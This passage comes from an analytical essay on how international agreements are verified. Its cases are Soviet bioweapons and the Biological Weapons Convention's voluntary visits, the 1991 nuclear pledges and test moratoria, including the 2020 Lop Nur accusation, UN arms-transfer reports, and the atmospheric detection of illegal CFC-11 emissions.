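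Insiders finally exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. The British and American governments pressed Moscow about it in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes, where their hosts denied any offensive work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. That year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia then used the new Form F to acknowledge past offensive work, but gave little detail.

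The returns did almost nothing to raise p, the chance of exposure, in the deterrence condition p × L > G. A defector had to supply the missing evidence. There is also little sign that the false returns increased L, the loss after exposure. In theory, a false return should bring a harsher response than silence, but the British and American governments at first kept the matter quiet, at a time when they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on many other issues.

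The admission did not settle what Russia still had. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a Trilateral Statement that provided for visits to one another's non-military biological sites, with visits to military sites to follow. Western experts toured civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts toured sites in the United States and Britain in return. The three governments failed to agree on rules for visiting the military laboratories. Russia objected to terms it considered one-sided, and the Western governments suspected it of hiding the remains of its programme. The visits had stopped by the mid-1990s, and the Western experts never got into the main Russian military laboratories, where their doubts were greatest.

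### Visits by invitation

In 2011, ten years after the protocol talks collapsed, France proposed that parties review one another voluntarily, an idea it took from the international body that combats money laundering. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024) describes the six exercises that followed.

| Host and date | What the guests examined | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| France, December 2013 | Biosafety, export controls and training; two laboratories | Experts from nine countries |
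| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, June–November 2015 | One another's returns; five facilities | Only one another's officials |
| Germany, August 2016 | A military research institute | More than 20 diplomats and experts from 21 countries |
| Morocco, May 2017 | Handling of dangerous germs; five institutions | 16 foreign experts from ten countries |
| Georgia, November 2018 | A public health laboratory | 19 experts from 17 countries |
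| Kyrgyzstan, August 2022 | Laws, including a draft on biosafety, through documents and talks | Officials from five countries and several international bodies |

The exercise in Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands came closest to checking the annual returns. Each government formed a team from its defence, health and foreign ministries, and most members had helped to write their own country's return. In the first phase, the teams assessed Form A (laboratories and defence programmes) and Form E (legislation) in one another's returns for 2015. They then met to resolve unclear points. In November they visited facilities that the three states had declared on Form A, including a Belgian defence laboratory in Brussels, to see whether the entries matched what was there.

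The teams found biosafety standards adequate in all three countries, but approaches to biosecurity (protecting pathogens from theft and misuse) differed in some respects. The officials who compile the annual declarations received detailed comments on their work that the secretariat could not have given them. Some participants wanted more time and a meeting before the visits to identify the points that needed attention.

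This procedure had most of the steps that the convention lacks: a declaration, a critical reading, questions and a site visit. But the reviewers started from the list of declared facilities, so they could have caught a false description of a laboratory much more easily than one that was left out. The three governments are also close allies with little reason to suspect one another, no outsider took part, and their written assessments are not public. The exercise is good evidence that reviewers can check a declaration with reasonable effort, but weak evidence of how the procedure would work between a suspicious reviewer and a reluctant host.

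Germany held a visit closer to an inspection in August 2016, when it opened the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, a military facility listed on its Form A, to experts from any party that wanted to come. A visiting team of four biologists and six expert observers examined rooms and equipment, interviewed staff and asked to see documents. They could submit written questions, request photographs and record the site's geographical coordinates. A second team of ten monitored the exercise. The visitors, monitors and institute staff then wrote a summary report together.

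The visitors reported that what they had seen reassured them that the institute's work was consistent with the convention, and they thought such visits could help to show that a facility complies. The staff under review helped to write the summary report, but a participant from outside government published a separate account, which offers a view the host did not help to write. The visit showed very little about Germany's other laboratories, but it did show that a military laboratory can admit foreign experts, including some from states that are not its allies, without giving up control of its secrets.

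Georgia used a similar method two years later at the Richard Lugar Center in Tbilisi. Four experts entered the high-containment laboratory while others looked over warehouses and nearby buildings, always with an escort. They observed nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes.

Critics object that the host picks the topic and the sites, sets the limits of access and usually selects the guests. Iran has warned that such exercises may create a "false sense of assurance", and Cuba doubts that a wholly voluntary measure can be used to assess how states carry out the convention. In October 2018 Russia complained in a diplomatic note that one exercise had created an illusion of transparency. Some experts at the French pilot said they would have preferred a formal verification system, and other states fear that visits by invitation will distract from negotiating one.

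Supporters reply that the exercises are mainly meant to improve how states carry out the convention and were never meant to replace verification. This is a fair answer for Morocco and Kyrgyzstan. Visitors to Morocco recommended that it draw up a list of dangerous materials and create a body to coordinate its ministries, and participants at a seminar in Rabat a year later worked on a plan to follow the advice. Kyrgyzstan got comments on its draft law and worked out where it needed foreign help. A government that wants to improve has no reason to hide its weak points from advisers, so the host's control of the exercise does little harm.

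The reply is less convincing for Germany and Georgia, which wanted to increase confidence in their compliance. The host's control is a serious weakness for that purpose. Espona suggests that the parties agree on standard templates for the focus of a visit, the information a host must reveal and a geographically balanced set of observers, which would leave fewer choices to the host. She also finds it unclear whether the exercises have had lasting effects, because the organisers did not include a way to measure them.

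### Before the 2027 review conference

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. They encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, by late August 2026. That figure overstates how much is settled. At the start of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and if the report as a whole fails, no delegation has to stand by the parts it accepted.

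On 21 August the group agreed on the section about confidence-building and transparency. Delegations had struggled to balance changes to the returns against voluntary measures such as visits. Russia, for example, wants states to declare military biological work they carry out in other countries. Several of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees considered this proposal politically motivated. A draft from August 2025 contained more modest ideas, including training for officials who compile returns, a better online portal, support for filing one form at a time and a process to discuss further changes. These would probably bring in more returns, but would not make anyone responsible for assessing them.

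The parties agree that the 2027 conference should create another working group on compliance and verification, open to all of them, but they disagree about its task. At the February 2026 session, the United States wanted the group to concentrate on the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Many others wanted a wider scope, which for some included the treaty's promises of peaceful cooperation. The parties also dispute whether the draft should mention legally binding measures. Some delegations maintain that an effective verification system requires them, and in August the United States again raised questions about the wording. By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed on most of the new group's topics.

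The current working group decides by consensus and has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The chair has asked delegations to find ways for the 2027 conference to put decisions into effect immediately, because some might otherwise have to wait until the 2032 conference. If everything goes to plan, the parties will then start discussing how to verify the convention, which came into force more than 50 years ago.

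## Nuclear weapons: the pledges of 1991 and the halt to testing

In speeches between September 1991 and January 1992, Washington and Moscow promised to withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons. Neither government signed an agreement or gave the other a right to check that the withdrawals took place. The promises, called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, are the best-known example of reciprocal unilateral pledges, in which one government announces a step it will take by itself and invites the other to match it.

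The nuclear powers have used the same method to stop testing, first in 1958 and again in the 1990s. But outsiders can detect a test much more easily than a warhead in a depot. Seismometers on other continents can pick up a large explosion, while a lorry carrying a warhead to a storage site looks like any other military lorry.

### Three speeches

President George H. W. Bush made the first pledges on 27 September 1991. In the text published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he called for steps "some on our own, some on their own, some together". Mikhail Gorbachev replied with Soviet pledges on 5 October. After the Soviet Union broke up in December, Boris Yeltsin confirmed those pledges for Russia on 29 January 1992 and added to them. All three leaders focused on short-range or "tactical" weapons, which armies and navies kept for use in battle.

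| Short-range weapons | Bush | Gorbachev | Yeltsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and missiles fired from the ground | Bring home and destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too | Same, and stop production |
| Weapons on ships, submarines and naval aircraft based on land | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest | Destroy a third |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | No pledge | Move to central storage, destroy some | Destroy half |
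| Bombs and missiles for other short-range aircraft | No pledge to withdraw those in Europe | Withdraw from front-line units if the United States did too | Destroy half |

The American ground-launched weapons are usually estimated at about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads, and the navy gave up several hundred weapons at sea. The Soviet figures are larger and much less certain. Estimates of the total Soviet stock of short-range warheads in 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov, whose estimate of the stock was near the top of that range, calculated that the pledges to destroy weapons covered about 13,700.

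### Why both governments moved so fast

The American armed forces no longer wanted many of these weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a study for General Colin Powell, the country's highest-ranking officer, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and prone to trouble, and because accurate conventional weapons could replace them for most purposes. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff strongly opposed the idea. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat. Thousands of small, portable warheads were spread across a country that was breaking up.

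Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons closely matched Washington's. Small teams also drafted the policy on both sides. They cite the former American official Susan Koch, who recalled that the State Department learned of the plan only at the last moment. Because the pledges were not treaties, neither president needed a legislature to ratify them. START, the treaty on long-range weapons signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994. A treaty on short-range warheads would have been harder still, because inspectors would have had to count objects small enough to fit in a lorry inside some of the most secret buildings in either country.

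The gain from cheating (G in the deterrence condition) was small for the weapons that both armies were glad to lose. Downs and colleagues would call much of this an easy promise. The pledges were looser for weapons that somebody still wanted. Civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the warheads for ship-launched cruise missiles in storage, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010. Bush left the American nuclear bombs in Europe out of his offer.

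The exchange still had some value. Bush was able to overrule his policy staff partly because he could expect a Soviet response, and Gorbachev's generals could accept larger cuts more easily once the Americans had moved. We can't know how much either side would have cut alone. The withdrawals were quick. In July 1992, Bush (1992) reported in *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative* that the American weapons covered by his order were back in the United States. By then, Russia had also collected the Soviet short-range warheads from the other republics.

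Ukraine came closest to demanding a check. In March 1992 it stopped sending warheads to Russia, complaining that it had no assurance the Russians would destroy them. It resumed the shipments after Moscow agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling. Ukraine could insist on this because it still had the warheads on its soil, while the United States had nothing similar to withhold.

### Three quarters of an unknown number

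In 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia had cut its short-range nuclear weapons by 75% and moved the rest to central storage. But Russia has never published the size of the original stock. A 75% cut would leave 3,000 warheads if the Soviet stock was 12,000, and more than 5,400 if it was 21,700. Because an outside estimate of either 3,000 or 5,400 would be consistent with the ministry's statement, it is almost impossible to contradict.

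American officials began to publicly question in 2004 whether Russia was keeping its pledges. The following year, a Russian general told them he could not say whether Russia would carry out all of them. The Americans' main complaint concerned the promise to destroy every warhead for the ground forces. Russia kept short-range missiles that could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and later replaced them with the newer Iskander, which could also carry either. The nuclear and conventional versions look alike from outside, so the United States relied mainly on its own intelligence and on statements by Russian officers, including one who told the press in 2003 that his missile troops still trained to use nuclear weapons.

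In 2020 the American government concluded that Russia was not keeping all of its pledges. The evidence it published was mostly remarks made between 1994 and 2008, and it kept further information in a classified annex. It acknowledged that the two governments had not discussed the matter in substance since the mid-2000s. Two years later the State Department found Russia in compliance with the initiatives, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Outsiders can't tell whether Russia changed its forces or the American government changed its reading of the evidence.

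The pledges of 1991 therefore have a mixed record. The withdrawals from ships, from Eastern Europe and from the former Soviet republics were large, and many people outside the Russian government could have noticed if they had not happened. The promise to destroy warheads inside Russia remains unconfirmed after more than three decades.

### The first halt to testing, 1958–1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain completed their own series first. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and after that all three powers stopped.

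The halt lasted almost three years, although its terms became vaguer. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow complained that a US ally was testing while the Soviet Union held back. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. That autumn it tested dozens more, including the largest ever, with a yield equivalent to about 50 million tonnes of TNT.

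The Soviet government had announced the tests and instruments around the world recorded them, so nobody had to prove a breach. But the preparations had gone on for months without an effective warning to the Americans. They resumed testing underground on a small scale in September and were not ready for a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962 President Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", but he went back on this in June 1963, when he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. By then each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, concluded that summer, banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require.

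Meanwhile, in 1960 and 1961, the American laboratory at Los Alamos carried out about 35 secret "hydronuclear" experiments that no outsider could have detected. Conventional explosives squeezed a little nuclear material just enough to start a chain reaction. The largest experiment released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower had approved the experiments on the understanding that they were not weapon tests. Whether he was right depends on how a weapon test is defined, which is still disputed today.

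### What instruments can detect

The present halt began when Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium on tests in his speech of October 1991. Britain last tested in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. France had joined the halt in 1992, but it openly left in 1995 for a final series of tests and then closed its test site, which none of the other four countries has formally done. Since 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out tests that everyone accepts as nuclear explosions.

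The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It had 179 ratifications by September 2026, according to an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). But it can enter into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and in February 2026 nine of those ratifications were missing. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the halt to testing among the largest powers still depends mainly on their own declarations.

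Unlike the pledges of 1991, these declarations can be checked with a monitoring network. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna operates 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Some record vibrations in the ground, while others detect sound waves in the oceans, detect very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions at once, whereas an earthquake comes from two masses of rock sliding past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Vibrations alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, so analysts also look for radioactive gases, chiefly xenon, which may leak from the rock days later or not at all. A station in northern Canada detected traces of xenon after North Korea's first test in 2006.

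*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), a response to American accusations against China, put the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. If a state tests a full-sized weapon underground, p, the chance of exposure, is therefore close to 1. For an explosion of a few tonnes, p may be close to zero, unless there is a spy in the state's ranks or another country has instruments nearby.

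A state can also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In 1966 American scientists exploded a nuclear device with a yield equivalent to 380 tonnes of TNT in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. They recorded a signal about 70 times weaker than they would have expected without the cavity. Muffling an explosion this much requires a large cavity in suitable rock, and satellites may detect the digging and the excavated rock.

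### What counts as an explosion

The nuclear powers maintain their weapons partly through "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States regards these as permitted. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, explains that a "supercritical" experiment does start such a reaction and would violate a ban on all nuclear yield, even if it released very little energy.

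The treaty's text does not define an explosion. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that Russia and China may therefore think the treaty allows very small chain reactions. A group of senior figures who advise the CTBTO (2019) insisted that all signatories understand the ban as "zero-yield". Even if they do, a supercritical experiment in an underground steel vessel can look the same from outside as a subcritical one nearby.

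For years the United States has accused Russia of violating the zero-yield standard. In 2019 the head of its Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. Russia denied the charge, and the state news agency TASS reports in *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* that the CTBTO confirmed Russia's compliance at the time. But when a network with a detection limit of about 500 tonnes detects nothing, that is only weak evidence that no experiments thousands of times smaller took place.

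### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered officials to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis", a post quoted in Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). He did not say what kind of test he meant. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests of "hundreds of tons". He accused China of using decoupling to hide the tests. This was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

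China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Floyd said the same day that the network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that later analysis had not changed this. Lewis also found no sign of a test in public seismic data.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are about 60 km apart. He said that both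 events were far below 500 tonnes and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

A rough calculation shows why. Seismologists use a formula, fitted to underground explosions at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, that relates magnitude m to yield Y in thousands of tonnes of TNT:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

For a magnitude of 2.75, Y is about 0.005, or 5 tonnes. A muffled explosion could have been much larger. Magnitude is a logarithm of signal strength, so a cavity that weakened the signal by a factor of 20 would lower the magnitude by about 1.3. Without the cavity, the magnitude would have been about 4.05, which corresponds to roughly 300 tonnes and matches DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". With muffling as strong as in Mississippi, the same calculation gives about 1,600 tonnes. But the recorded magnitude fits an unmuffled blast of 5 tonnes just as well.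 The formula is also unreliable so far below the explosions it is based on, and the rock at Lop Nur, unlike that in Mississippi, is not salt. Choosing between these explanations requires the shape of the waves, radioactive gas or other intelligence, and the American government has published little of what it has.

The timing of the accusation also does little to show whether China conducted a test. The American compliance report of April 2025 did not mention one, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out. The US government could have needed years to analyse or declassify the evidence, or it could have looked for grounds to accuse China after Trump's order. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, leaves open whether there was a test below the network's detection limit, a test that its analysts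 missed, or no test.

Once in force, the treaty would let a party request an on-site inspection in a case like this. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council agreed, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, aftershocks and traces of digging. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). For now, no third party has the authority to inspect, so the United States can keep repeating its charge and China can deny it indefinitely.

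Better instruments would narrow the dispute. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment intended to make muffled tests easier to detect. But outsiders would still be unable to detect tests below some size, and a ban on all nuclear yield forbids those too. A limit of 500 tonnes would have been easier to monitor, though it would have permitted the tests that Washington alleges.

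### When each side waits for the other

Governments can make reciprocal pledges quickly because each decides alone, and they can end them just as quickly. Vladimir Putin has said that Russia will keep to the test ban until another country tests. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reported that, on the day Yeaw presented his evidence, he also indicated that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that in August he was still citing the alleged Chinese tests to justify American preparations. If each side's restraint depends on what it believes about the other, even a false accusation can end the arrangement.

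Washington and Moscow may nonetheless be trying the method again. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia then said it would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did, and a media report described talks on an informal understanding not to load extra warheads onto existing missiles. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, which New START relied on inspectors to check. Asked whether the two sides had struck such a deal, Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement," according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

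## Arms transfers, ozone and climate: national reports checked against other data

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test that a government denies. For many other promises, outsiders start with the state's own written report and need other data to check it against. If a state reports an arms sale, the buyer's report should list the same weapons. If it reports that its factories have stopped making a gas, scientists can measure how much of that gas is still reaching the air. National reports on greenhouse gases are harder to check this way, and the Paris Agreement on climate change relies mainly on experts who read them.

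### Two reports of the same sale

Since 1993, the United Nations has asked its members to report their arms imports and exports every year to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. Reporting is voluntary. The Register covers seven categories of weapon: battle tanks, other armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, combat planes, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. It is meant to build confidence between states and to give warning when one of them is accumulating a dangerous stock of weapons.

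Each sale should appear twice in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, once from the exporter and once from the importer. If one government reports 20 tanks and the other reports 12, at least one of the entries needs explaining. Comparing the reports reveals this discrepancy without an inspection in either country.

Exporters' and importers' entries seldom match. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2015) compared early reports for 2014 and found 50 cases in which both the exporter and the importer had filed. The two reports agreed exactly in five cases (10%). In six (12%), both sides listed the transfer but gave different numbers, and in 39 (78%), only one side listed it. The sample is small because only 35 states had filed by July 2015. But late filing cannot explain the mismatches, since both governments in each case had already filed.

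Many of the errors look like carelessness or differences in definition, and among so many of these a deliberately false entry would be hard to spot. The United States reported delivering 20 F-16 aircraft to Egypt in 2013, although it had delivered only eight before suspending military aid. Britain reported eight Typhoon aircraft for Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer reported 11. The British government explained that it gives a yearly average based on export licences instead of counting deliveries. Governments also disagree about when a transfer takes place, for example when a buyer takes ownership of an aircraft one year and flies it home the next.

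Comparing the buyer's and seller's reports also fails when both leave out the same sale. The United States delivered five P-8I patrol aircraft to India in 2014, and neither country reported them. Britain and Ireland both omitted an armed patrol ship. SIPRI noticed these omissions because it keeps its own database of arms transfers, drawn from company announcements and other public sources. A buyer and seller who both want secrecy can leave out a sale deliberately, which would also be a problem for anyone tracing AI chips through trade data.

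Participation has fallen too. The Register received 126 reports for 2001, its highest total, and between 113 and 123 for each of the next five years. SIPRI counted only 45 for 2016 and 48 for 2017. Participation has since partly recovered, to 69 reports for 2024, or 36% of UN members, according to *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops about reporting*, a news item from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). If a large exporter always files but only 36% of its customers do, nobody can check roughly two thirds of its sales against a buyer's report.

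The states that don't report are often the ones whose neighbours would most like to know what they are buying. SIPRI (2019) found that participation was particularly low in regions with tension and conflict. The Middle East was the original reason for creating the Register, but Turkey was the only state in the region to appear in the early returns for 2014, and Saudi Arabia, the region's largest importer, had never filed. Even so, the Register seems to have captured more than 90% of the world's arms trade over two decades, because most of the big exporters report. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* argues that such instruments would be "almost worthless" without those exporters. For most sales, readers therefore have a report from only one of the two governments involved.

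A legal duty to report helps only somewhat. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, obliges its parties to report their imports and exports every year, and its first reporting form largely copied the Register's. According to Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaigning groups, 68% of the parties had filed reports for 2024 by the time it began its analysis. That is nearly twice the Register's rate, though states that join such a treaty are probably more willing to report anyway. According to the treaty's secretariat, the parties also kept 31% of submitted reports confidential, so outside researchers cannot check those against other data.

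### A gas that should have been disappearing

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires states to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Each government reports its own production to the treaty's secretariat. According to those reports, world production of CFC-11 was close to zero from 2006, ahead of a complete ban in 2010. No international inspectors visit factories to confirm the figures.

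But CFC-11 has no natural source, it mixes through the whole atmosphere within a few years, and it survives there for decades. Scientists can therefore calculate the world's total emissions from air samples taken at remote places, using a simple balance:

emissions = yearly loss − yearly fall in the amount in the air

Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly one part in 57.5 of the gas each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the average concentration was about 248 parts per trillion, and one part per trillion amounts to some 24,000 tonnes worldwide, so the atmosphere held nearly 6 million tonnes and lost about 103,000 tonnes a year. But the concentration fell by only 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or 50,000 tonnes, so new emissions must have replaced the other 53,000 tonnes. Emissions this large were not surprising, because old foam and refrigeration equipment still contained a large stock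 of the gas, known as the "bank", which leaks out slowly.

The leak should have shrunk as the bank emptied. Instead, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the fall in concentration had slowed by about half after 2012. Using a model that treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately, they estimated emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%. (The ranges for CFC-11 emissions here are one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying inside them.)

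One weakness of the balance is that the gas would also decline more slowly if less of it reached the stratosphere, where winds vary from year to year. Montzka and colleagues tested this with two detailed models of the atmosphere and found that changes in the winds might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, as one would expect if someone in the north were releasing more gas. This difference did not grow in any simulation that held emissions constant after 2012.

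Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia as a source of CFC-11. Polluted air from that region reaches the observatory in autumn, carrying other industrial gases. From 2013 onward, CFC-11 levels rose and fell with those gases, which they had not done before.

The gas could have come from old foam or from new production. Old foam alone could explain the measurements only if it had started leaking twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Demolishing buildings releases some CFC-11, but an increase from demolition should have appeared first in rich countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

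### Locating the source

Measurements in Hawaii cannot identify the province that emissions came from, because the plume disperses before it gets there. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used two closer stations, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

The instruments there measure the air many times a day. They record the background concentration when the wind comes off the open ocean and a spike above it when the wind has crossed a source. For each measurement, a computer model uses weather data to trace the air backwards and estimate how much emissions from each area would have raised the reading. The researchers then look for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces all the spikes.

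A simplified example shows how two readings can separate two sources. Suppose that on Monday the wind is such that every 1,000 tonnes a year from province A adds 0.5 parts per trillion at the station, and every 1,000 tonnes from province B adds 0.1. On Tuesday the wind has shifted and the two figures are reversed. The station measures 3.6 above background on Monday and 2.4 on Tuesday. If a and b are the emissions of the two provinces in thousands of tonnes, then

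0.5a + 0.1b = 3.6

0.1a + 0.5b = 2.4

The only solution is a = 6.5 and b = 3.5. Real calculations use thousands of readings and a much finer map. The wind data contain errors, so no solution fits perfectly, and researchers run several models and compare the answers.

Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China was emitting around 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers named Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces as the main source. That increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, because the two stations receive little air from western China and most of the world has no comparable station.

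EIA, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, gathered evidence on the ground. It contacted Chinese makers of polyurethane foam, and more than 85% of the companies it surveyed confirmed that they used CFC-11. This showed what the gas was used for, which air samples could not. But a survey like this can't show how many tonnes were used, and the companies may not have been typical of the industry.

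### China's response and the decline

China inspected its own industry in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the new measures included laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in finished products. The inspectors found some illegal production, but far too little to account for the measured emissions. They may have missed some factories or arrived after others had closed.

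Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global measuring networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |
| Increase to the elevated years | 13 ± 7 | 7 ± 4 |
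| Decrease by 2019 | 17 ± 7 | 10 ± 3 |

The changes in global emissions are more certain than the ± 10 on the totals suggests. Much of that uncertainty is about how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, and an error in that lifetime would shift every year's total in the same direction. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global decrease. Nobody has located the rest of the decrease, or the rest of the earlier increase.

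The damage was limited because the episode was short. In *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, an assessment for the Montreal Protocol, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) estimated that the extra emissions would delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. Some of the harm is still to come, because producers probably put most of the gas into foam, which will leak for decades. The worldwide bank of CFC-11 held in foam and other products may have grown by 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

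### How much exposure achieved

The timing suggests that exposure was the main reason emissions fell. Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018. Global emissions were still high that year, but in 2019 they were 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes lower. According to NOAA's factsheet, the treaty's advisers detected a problem "and positive change resulted".

However, some of the illegal production had probably stopped before anyone published the discovery. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another gas, CFC-12, alongside it, so emissions of these two chemicals are a clue to how much CFC-11 is being made. Chipperfield and colleagues report that CFC-12 emissions from eastern China dropped suddenly in about 2016 and that carbon tetrachloride emissions there fell in about 2017. CFC-11 emissions would have fallen later, as manufacturers used up their stocks and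 new foam released its first gas.

News of the puzzling slowdown may have spread early. Montzka had presented it at two scientific meetings in 2016, but there is no public evidence that this influenced Chinese regulators or producers. General environmental enforcement or a change in the price of substitutes could also explain an early fall. Exposure probably hastened the end of the remaining production and made it harder to restart, but the evidence does not show that it caused the whole decline.

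Conditions were also favourable. Foam makers and their suppliers gained from the cheating, while the Chinese government was embarrassed by it. The government could act against them without giving up anything it valued, and no public evidence suggests that it had ordered the production. This resembles the situation Chayes and Chayes consider typical, in which a government has trouble making its own citizens comply. The Soviet government, which ran its biological weapons programme itself, had far more reason to deny what others found.

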